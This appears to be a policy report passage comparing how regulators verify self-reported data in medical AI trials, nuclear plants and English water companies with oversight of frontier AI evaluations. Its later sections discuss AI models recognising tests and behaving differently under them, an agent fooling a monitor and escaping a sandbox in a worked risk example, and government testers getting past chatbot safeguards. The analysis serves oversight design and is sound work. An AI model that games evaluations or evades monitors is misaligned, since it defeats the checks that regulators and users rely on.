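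| Measure | What it means | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the disease whom the system detects | Above 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | Share of people without the disease whom the system clears | Above 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The system also met a target for how often it could obtain usable images, with a result of 96.1%.

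In a group of 1,000 people with the same disease rate as the trial participants, about 238 would have the disease. At the measured error rates, the system would miss about 30 of them and wrongly refer about 71 of the 762 people without it.

The 85% sensitivity target was demanding, since ophthalmologists judged by the same standard average between 33% and 73%, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *The Numbers Behind the First FDA-Approved Autonomous AI Diagnostic System*. However, the trial did not establish that the system's true sensitivity was above 85%, because the confidence interval extends down to 81.8%. With 198 patients to detect, a system with a true sensitivity of 83% would have about a 22% chance of measuring above 85%. The specificity result is more convincing because its whole confidence interval is above the target.

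The trial was not fully independent of IDx, because the principal investigator, Michael Abràmoff, was also the company's founder and president. A separate reading centre reduced this problem, because it, rather than the company, decided which patients had the disease. The targets were also fixed before the trial, so the company could not lower them after seeing the results.

When the FDA cleared the system, the American Academy of Ophthalmology reported 87.3% sensitivity and 89.5% specificity, slightly different from the published results above. Both sets of figures meet the targets, but the difference of about one percentage point in specificity could have changed the outcome if the result had been closer to the target.

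The company later reused the trial to test a software update. According to Innolitics, a medical software consultancy that summarized the company's 2022 filing, version 2.3 had a sensitivity of 87.69% on 850 of the original participants, compared with 87.37% for version 2.0. Specificity rose from 89.53% to 90.07%, but the share of participants for whom the system could give a result fell from 96.35% to 95.18%. Reusing participants makes the versions easy to compare and avoids the cost of a new trial. But the gain in sensitivity is less than one patient in 198, and a company can tune an update to patients whose results it has already studied.

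There is no sign that anyone falsified the IDx-DR results, but other companies have deceived the FDA. In 2013, the American subsidiary of Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, pleaded guilty to charges that included making false statements to the agency. In annual reports filed in 2006 and 2007, the company had given false dates for tests of how well its drugs kept over time. Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million to settle the criminal and civil cases. The tests were routine manufacturing tests rather than clinical trials, so a public trial register would not have revealed the false dates.

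### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced its Reactor Oversight Process in 2000 because critics considered the previous system of rating American nuclear plants inconsistent and subjective. Plants now report 17 performance indicators every quarter. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, writes the guideline that defines the indicators, and the NRC has accepted it. Reporting is voluntary, but federal rules require any information a plant submits to be complete and accurate in all material respects.

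NRC's *Performance Indicator Verification* (2024), a procedure for inspectors, lists the indicators and the records to compare them with.

| Area | Indicators | Examples of records to check |
|---|---|---|
| Events that could lead to an accident | Unplanned scrams (rapid shutdowns), scrams with complications, unplanned changes in power | Event reports, operating logs |
| Safety systems | Functional failures, and the availability and reliability of five systems, such as emergency power | Event reports, maintenance and engineering records |
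| Barriers against a release | Radioactivity and leakage of the water that cools the reactor | Chemical analyses, daily leakage measurements |
| Emergency preparedness | Performance in drills, staff participation, readiness of facilities and equipment | Attendance records, drill results |
| Radiation and security | Control of workers' exposure, radioactive releases, performance of security equipment | Exposure records, release reports |

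The NRC rates each indicator green, white, yellow or red, from best to worst, though some indicators don't use all four colours. For unplanned scrams, the plant reports the number per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, or nearly ten months of continuous running. The indicator turns white above 3, yellow above 6 and red above 25. A reactor with four scrams in 7,500 hours would have a rate of 4 × 7,000 / 7,500 = 3.7, which is white. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* gives the example of Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, whose indicator turned white after its fourth unplanned scram in the second quarter of 2016.

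Other indicators turn white when coolant leakage exceeds half the limit in the plant's licence, when staff get less than 90% of their emergency decisions and notifications right in drills, or when fewer than 80% of key emergency staff have taken part in a drill or real event in the past two years. Plants with worse colours get more inspections.

Until 2026, inspectors checked a sample of every plant's data annually. For scrams, they compared the reported number with the plant's event reports and confirmed the hours of operation. For leakage, they could also watch staff take the measurement, since a reading could be wrong even if it was reported accurately. The NRC estimated that the annual check would take 25 to 31 hours at a site with two reactors, about 1.5% of the 2,012 hours it allowed for all routine inspections there. The checks could be this brief partly because the NRC stations at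 least two inspectors at every operating plant, and a plant would find it hard to hide a scram from people who work there every day.

Other counts depend more on interpretation. A plant may leave out an apparent safety-system failure if an engineering analysis shows that the system could still have done its job. The inspector must then check whether the analysis's assumptions are valid. If an inspector and a plant disagree about what the guideline requires, they can raise the question through a public process, and the answer guides other plants too. Under the procedure, inspectors also report cases where following the reporting rules leads to less safe actions, such as delaying a sensible reduction in power because it would count against an indicator.

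When someone finds an error, the plant must correct the figure and record the problem in its system for fixing faults. The error can also violate the federal rule on accuracy. The NRC's *Discrepant or Unreported Performance Indicator Data* (2026) calls an error "major" if correcting it would push the indicator over a threshold and so could change the NRC's response. If the plant doesn't resolve a major or repeated error, the NRC can collect the data itself or add inspections. On its public website, the NRC replaces the indicator's colour rating with grey and a "D" for discrepant until it is satisfied that the plant can report correctly.

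Correct indicators can still miss a serious danger. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acidic coolant had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold back the coolant. The corrosion had gone on for several years, but the plant's performance indicators were green because none of them measured it. The company later agreed to pay $28 million over false information its staff had given the NRC about the reactor's condition. That information was separate from the indicators, so checking the indicators against their source records would not have shown that it was false.

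The NRC has since reduced its checks. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (February 2026), NRC staff proposed abolishing the separate procedure for verifying indicators. They reported that it had led to very few violations or findings, and that very few of those had moved an indicator across a threshold. Inspectors had also told them that the work took more time than its importance for safety justified. The staff proposed moving the important checks into other procedures and letting inspectors focus on whatever was most relevant at each plant. Checks on emergency preparedness indicators would happen every two years.

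NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records that the commission approved the proposals on 25 March. The NRC has retired the verification procedure. The proposals and the changes it had already approved together cut direct inspection hours by 38%.

The staff cited evidence that plants had become safer. The average number of indicators worse than green was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014, but this is weak support for reducing checks on the indicators, because the plants report the indicators themselves. The staff also found that the annual number of scrams had roughly halved and that events classed as possible precursors to an accident had fallen by about 60%. These declines are better evidence of improvement, because plants can't easily hide such events.

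It is harder to tell whether the plants' reports will stay accurate. Inspectors found few errors, but plants may have been careful only because they expected to be checked. The NRC could test this by continuing to check a small random sample of indicators at every plant and watching whether the error rate rises.

### Water supply

In England, the water regulator Ofwat sets performance commitments for water companies on matters such as pollution incidents, sewage flooding in homes and treatment works' compliance with their permits. A company that misses its targets may have to return money to customers, but companies can also gain money under the scheme. For 2021–22, Anglian Water had to return £8.5 million, while Bristol Water gained £0.6 million. Companies therefore have a direct financial interest in the figures they report.

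Companies also measure their own pollution, under a system called operator self-monitoring. They sample the treated waste water leaving their works, and the Environment Agency uses the results to judge whether they comply with the permits it issues.

Ofwat (2019) concluded that Southern Water had deliberately misreported the performance of its treatment works. One method was to ensure that no treated water was flowing when someone came to take a sample. Utility Week's *Breakdown* explains that the works was then automatically recorded as compliant. If a works would have failed three of its 12 samples in a year, stopping the flow on those three days would have given it a record of 12 passes. An auditor could have retested every sample in the laboratory without finding anything wrong, because the samples that would have failed were never taken.

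Southern Water's sewage treatment failures took place over seven years, starting in 2010, according to Process Engineering's *Ofwat £126 million charge to Southern Water for sewage treatment failures*. Ofwat's summary of the case states that the company gave the regulator false information in February 2016 about its performance between 2010 and 2015. In June 2017, Ofwat sent the company a detailed request for information, explaining its concerns that the company might be breaking the rules. Ofwat (2019) says in its penalty notice that Southern Water discovered serious irregularities in its sampling in November 2017, while gathering material for its reply. The deception therefore came to light because the regulator asked for underlying records, not through the company's routine samples.

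Ofwat had reason to be suspicious of Southern Water, which it had fined £20.3 million in February 2008 for deliberately misreporting customer service data. The sampling fraud began about two years later, so the fine evidently did not make the company's reports reliable.

For the sampling fraud and its other failures at the treatment works, Southern Water agreed to a package worth £126 million. The Consumer Council for Water's *Southern Water to pay customers £123 million after investigation* gives the breakdown:

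- £91.2 million that the company should already have paid for poor performance
- £31.7 million returned to customers in place of a larger fine
- £3 million as a fine

The company would have owed the £91.2 million if it had reported honestly, so the punishment was only £34.7 million. Suppose such a package were the only consequence, and a company expected to pay £91.2 million if it reported honestly or about £126 million if it was caught lying. Lying would save it money on average whenever its chance of getting caught was below 72% (91.2/125.9). When detection is unlikely, a penalty has to be much larger than the gain to deter fraud.

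The Environment Agency also prosecuted Southern Water. In July 2021, a court fined the company £90 million after it pleaded guilty to thousands of illegal sewage discharges between 2010 and 2015. The fine was for pollution rather than for misreporting to Ofwat, but it greatly increased the total cost of the company's conduct.

As part of the 2019 settlement, Southern Water promised to be more open, and it now publishes information on pollution incidents, sewage spills and whether its treated waste water meets the required standards. Some of the data come from the Environment Agency. The trade publication Megaproject reports that Ofwat later reviewed how the company had carried out its commitments. Southern Water's shareholders agreed to provide another £2 million, on top of £11.5 million already promised for improvements, and Ofwat decided not to impose a further penalty.

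The Water (Special Measures) Act 2025 strengthened the law by allowing prison sentences of up to two years for people who obstruct investigations by the water regulators. In July 2025, the government announced that it would abolish Ofwat, create a single water regulator and replace operator self-monitoring with a more transparent system that it called open monitoring.

Continuous flow measurements would make Southern Water's method harder to repeat, because they would show if a works stopped discharging only on sampling days. The regulators could also stop treating a missing sample as a pass. They could require an unannounced repeat visit if nothing is flowing when the sampler arrives, and they could publish how often each works fails to provide a sample.

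## Where AI evaluation data differ and what could carry over

Carmakers, drug companies, nuclear plants and water companies face checks on their data that mostly don't apply to developers of frontier AI (the most capable models). The table shows the situation as of December 2026.

| | Agreed reference test | Duty to keep raw records | Repeat testing by a regulator | Outcome data from use | Penalty for false data |
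|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emissions (US) | Five standard tests | Yes | 10% to 15% of tests | Tests of privately owned cars | Fines, prosecution |
| Medicines (US) | None for all drugs, but each trial has a protocol fixed in advance | Yes | The regulator reanalyses data and visits clinics | Reports of harm to patients | Loss of approval, fines, prosecution |
| Nuclear power (US) | Shared definitions of 17 indicators | Yes | Inspectors compare some figures with plant records | Shutdowns, equipment failures, accidents | Extra inspections, enforcement action |
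| Waste water (England) | Sampling rules and permit limits | Yes | Regulators request records and inspect sites | Pollution incidents, sewage spills | Repayments, fines, prosecution |
| Frontier AI (EU) | None, only rules on test quality | Descriptions and results of tests for 10 years, but not clearly every transcript | Possible, but not routine | Incident reports, monitoring after release | Fines |
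| Frontier AI (US) | None | In California, material redacted from published documents, for five years | Voluntary tests, and one covert test by a federal agency | Incident reports under state law | In California, civil penalties for some false statements |

The EU's entries on test quality, records and monitoring come from its voluntary code of practice. China is closer to the vehicle model in that it has fixed pass marks and its officials can test models with their own questions. But each Chinese provider writes the questions for its own assessment.

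Unlike a carmaker, a developer that follows the EU code doesn't have to wait for approval before it launches a product. However, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lets the European Commission keep a model off the market in urgent cases if it finds initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

Some people doubt that older industries' methods can work for AI at all. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that tests of AI lose their value unusually fast because models adapt to them. They still see a use for measurement, but consider it inherently unstable. One could go further and argue, for five reasons, that AI is too different for those methods to work.

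### The product changes with every release

A test result applies to one version of a model, and developers replace versions often. Car regulators face a milder form of this problem. In the United States, carmakers group engines with similar designs and expected emissions into an "engine family" and must test representative vehicles for each new family.

The EU code has a comparable rule, which lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed if three conditions hold. The new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen. It must score no higher on quick capability tests, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must not know of any difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The developer can then skip outside testing for that risk. If the older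 model later turns out not to be a sound reference, the developer has six months to find another or complete the full assessment.

The comparison with engines fails because engines of the same design burn fuel in much the same way, whereas a little extra training can change a model's behaviour in areas nobody thought to test. Under the code, only differences that the developer knows about count. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than its predecessor on OpenAI's synthetic cybersecurity conversations but clearly worse on real ones, so a quick check on the synthetic set would have missed the decline.

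Still, frequent change is a reason to test more often. A new flagship model will normally score higher than the old one, so it can't use the shortcut and needs a full assessment, as a new engine family does. The European Commission also expects a developer to finish a new assessment before releasing any deliberate change that materially undermines its case for a model's safety. For smaller changes, Gasser and colleagues point to the FDA's guidance on medical devices that use AI, under which a company describes in advance the changes it plans and how it will validate each one.

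Developers can rerun an automated refusal test on every version of a model at little cost, but a laboratory study of whether a model helps people handle dangerous biology takes months. They can't repeat the study for every version, so its results will often describe an older model.

### A disclosed test is soon spoiled

Developers can train on any questions they have seen. Exam boards have dealt with the same problem for generations by publishing the syllabus, keeping each exam secret until the day it is sat, and writing a new one for the next year.

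A regulator could do much the same. If it had a bank of 10,000 questions and gave each new model 500 unused ones, the bank would last for 20 models. For a single developer with one major release every 110 days, that is about six years, provided that developers don't pass questions to one another.

Unlike exam candidates, who can't photograph the paper, AI developers can usually record every test question, because the model runs on their computers. The EU has begun to address this. The European Commission can require a developer to switch off logging of the Commission's tests to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Under the code, developers promise not to store or analyse outside evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, and never to train on them.

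Even with logging switched off, a dishonest developer could keep a hidden log. The Commission can ask for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and its experts might then find the hidden log, but only if they know where to look. Switching off the logs also leaves the developer without its own evidence if it wants to dispute the result, so the Commission would have to keep a complete record.

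Keeping questions secret also means that fewer people can spot faulty ones, as the errors in FrontierMath illustrate. Exam boards often publish old papers, and a regulator could publish used questions too, unless the questions themselves were dangerous.

### No reference method exists

Regulators have often started work before they had a settled method. The NRC oversaw reactors for decades before it introduced common indicators, and the EPA began special testing for defeat devices only after the Volkswagen scandal.

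Missing standards can delay regulation, as the EU has shown. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, partly because technical standards were late. The new dates are fixed, however, and do not depend on when the standards are ready. The separate duties for general-purpose models already apply.

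The precedent is weaker where people disagree about what to measure. Two laboratories measuring nitrogen oxides in the same exhaust can expect similar results, but "resistance to misuse" has no comparable unit of measurement. If a regulator standardised a poor test too early, every developer might optimise for the wrong thing.

Medicines are a better model for AI evaluation than cars. No single test suits every drug, because a painkiller and a cancer treatment need different trials. The FDA therefore relies on a protocol that each company fixes in advance. AI developers could fix their protocols in advance now, even for tests that no other developer uses.

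### The system may recognise the test

The EPA responded to Volkswagen's test-detecting software by varying its tests and measuring exhaust on the road. Evaluators can similarly reword their scenarios, use real conversations and test released models unannounced. They can also change one detail of a scenario at a time and rerun the same model snapshot thousands of times to see which details affect its behavior, which would be very expensive with a car.

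Gasser and colleagues identify the main weakness in this comparison: Volkswagen's engineers had to design the deception, whereas a model can learn to behave differently under test without anyone telling it to. Regulators could demand an explanation from Volkswagen and prosecute the people responsible. An AI developer may not know which clues its model uses to detect a test, and fining the developer wouldn't remove them.

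But they go too far in saying that nothing separates an evaluation from the model's adaptation to it. Answering test questions doesn't normally change a model. Lasting changes come from training, and the developer decides what goes into it. The developer can exclude a particular test, but the model may still learn what tests tend to look like from other material.

A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave more safely in it than in real use. OpenAI found that some of its models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Evaluators therefore can't correct for test recognition by assuming every score is too favourable, and need to compare test results with behaviour in use.

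### The worst outcomes are too rare to measure

Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic by counting past ones. Nuclear regulators face the same difficulty with meltdowns, so they track more frequent events that could lead to one, such as unplanned shutdowns and failures of safety equipment. Brundage and colleagues draw a similar lesson from safety engineering, where near misses often give early warning of serious accidents.

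As a simplified example, suppose an AI agent can cause a disaster only if it ignores its instructions, a monitor fails to notice and the sandbox fails to contain it. Each of these failures happens once in 100 attempts. If they are independent, all three will happen together once in a million attempts (0.01³). Showing directly that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million attempts without a disaster, but a few thousand tests of each safeguard would be enough to estimate its failure rate.

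The multiplication is only valid if the failures are independent. An agent clever enough to fool the monitor might also be good at escaping the sandbox. If the sandbox always failed whenever the other two safeguards did, the true rate would be one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Nuclear engineers also worry about shared causes, such as a flood that disables several pumps at once, but an AI agent, unlike a flood, can search for weaknesses. Engineers also know much more about how a reactor accident unfolds than anyone knows about how an AI catastrophe would.

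Precursor counts can show that safeguards are getting worse, but they can't yet support a credible estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Many other AI failures, such as successful jailbreaks and help with fraud, are common enough to count directly, so the rarity of catastrophes is no reason to leave them unchecked.

### What incident reports and monitoring can supply

The EU code sets deadlines for developers to report serious incidents involving their models. Each deadline is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

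| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections | 15 days |

Developers must update the report at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final version within 60 days after that. It must cover the chain of events, the inputs that led to the harmful output, any safeguards that failed or were bypassed, and related patterns from monitoring, which can include near-miss data.

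Details from reports of real misuse can help validate a test. If criminals used a model for fraud by spreading a request over 30 messages, and the developer's fraud test had only single questions, the report would show that the test omitted this kind of misuse. Recounting the test's results would not reveal that gap.

The AI Office can draw on more than developers' own reports. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. Mätzler also reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers.

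Incident counts are a poor measure of how often a model fails. If a developer reports 12 incidents in 100 million conversations one year and 20 in 400 million the next, the count has risen but the rate has fallen by more than half. The count may also rise because the developer has started looking harder for incidents. A regulator that punished every increase would discourage developers from looking for them.

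Random samples of real conversations can show how often a model gives harmful answers after release. Suppose a developer predicts from testing that a model will answer 1% of harmful requests harmfully. After release, graders check a random sample of 3,000 harmful requests from real users and find 60 harmful answers. That is 2%, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point, so the prediction was too low. But the developer first has to find the harmful requests among millions of harmless ones, and if its classifier misses the most cleverly disguised ones, the 2% will also be too low.

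Developers can also collect such samples only when they run the model themselves. Once people download a model, its developer normally can't see what they do with it. The code suggests watching public forums, software repositories and known malware. This may find cases of misuse, but it can't produce a failure rate.

A March 2026 NIST report, cited by Gasser and colleagues, found that monitoring after release still lacked validated methods and even common terminology, although testing before release had become more sophisticated.

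### Which practices could apply now

Developers could start keeping raw records immediately, since text is cheap to store. A very long agent run of 100 million tokens produces roughly 400 megabytes, so a thousand such runs would fit on one hard drive. A useful rule would require developers to keep the transcripts, the grader's verdicts, the log of all runs, the harness and the exact model snapshot, with strong security for dangerous material.

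The EU code requires developers to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, with the results, for at least 10 years after a model's launch. These descriptions are less complete than transcripts, but the AI Office can ask for a large random sample of inputs and outputs, which gives developers a reason to keep them. Waiting for an incident before preserving records is risky, according to the code, because a developer may have lost or overwritten the relevant information by the time it learns of one. Brundage and colleagues include test logs and records of computing use among the material that developers could open to auditors.

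Repeat tests on a sample could also begin now, at least for released models. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators triggered safeguards on all four but got past them, and obtained information usable in an attack from each in under 12 hours of testing. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the products. The results are good evidence that each product had weaknesses, but they don't confirm or refute any published refusal rate, because the investigators did not repeat the developers' tests.

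To repeat those tests, a regulator needs the developer's prompts, harness and model snapshot. The European Commission can now demand as much access as the developer's employees have, including access to the model's weights and source code. But while the EPA checks routinely, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can evaluate a model when the information it has requested is insufficient or when its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. A developer that supplies enough information and draws no warnings might never face a repeat test. Random selection would keep developers from counting on that. EU product law already works somewhat like this. Manufacturers of many goods declare that their products meet the rules, and the authorities spot-check them.

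Qualified testers will be hard to find because many of the most experienced evaluators work with developers, and when the European Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The AI Office is also still working out how longer assessments inside companies should operate. The Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on what access evaluators should have in these assessments and on what grounds a developer may redact or delay their findings.

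Customers could also do some repeat testing, if their contracts let them. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes an AI company whose licence would have barred a law school from any "test or review" of its product. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues note that such a term would conflict with US federal purchasing rules, under which agencies must be able to test AI they use for high-stakes purposes. Lawmakers could extend that protection to other customers.

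Developers could already set tests in advance for anything they can count, such as refusals or successful jailbreaks. They would need a public register like the one for drug trials, but the EU code doesn't require one. Gasser and colleagues are wary of fixed numbers and want every major evaluation framework to have an expiry date. Setting tests in advance is compatible with expiry dates, since a developer could keep a test fixed for one release and review it before the next. Signs that a test is becoming less useful include a sudden jump to near-perfect scores and rising scores without better results in use.

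Only some checks against actual use are possible now. Developers that run their own models could already publish predicted and observed failure rates side by side. Outsiders would need a way to sample conversations without compromising users' privacy, for example by working on the developer's premises with identifying details removed. Regulators would need common definitions of an incident and a near miss, plus figures for total use to calculate rates. The EU's reporting rules and New York's, which begin in January 2027, will produce incident reports, but not necessarily figures for total use.

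Developers already risk fines under the EU's AI Act if they give the AI Office incomplete or misleading information, and California penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Neither law will deter much fraud unless someone is likely to discover it. Brundage and colleagues warn that even financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, so regulators will also need developers' employees to be willing to speak up.

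Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. Some of its employees acted on the regulator's behalf, and in internal surveys cited by Brundage and colleagues, 39% reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. An AI developer's staff may be the only people who know that a published figure was the best of ten runs. They can report this through the AI Office's whistleblower channel, and if the developer had to keep records, officials could check the report against them.
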